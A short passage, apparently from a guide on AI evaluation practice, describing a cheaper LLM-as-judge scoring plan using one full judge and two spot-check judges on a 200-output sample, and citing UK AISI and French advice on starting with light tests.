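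A cheaper plan is to have one judge score everything and two others score a random 200 of the outputs, which would take 1,500 calls. If the judges agree and the leading system is far ahead, the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, they can pay for the rest of the panel or withhold the ranks that are close. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from France's evaluation institute, which recommends first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests. According to NAAIMES, it is an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A team that can afford only one judge can still publish a useful result if it names the judge and limits the claim to that judge's scores.
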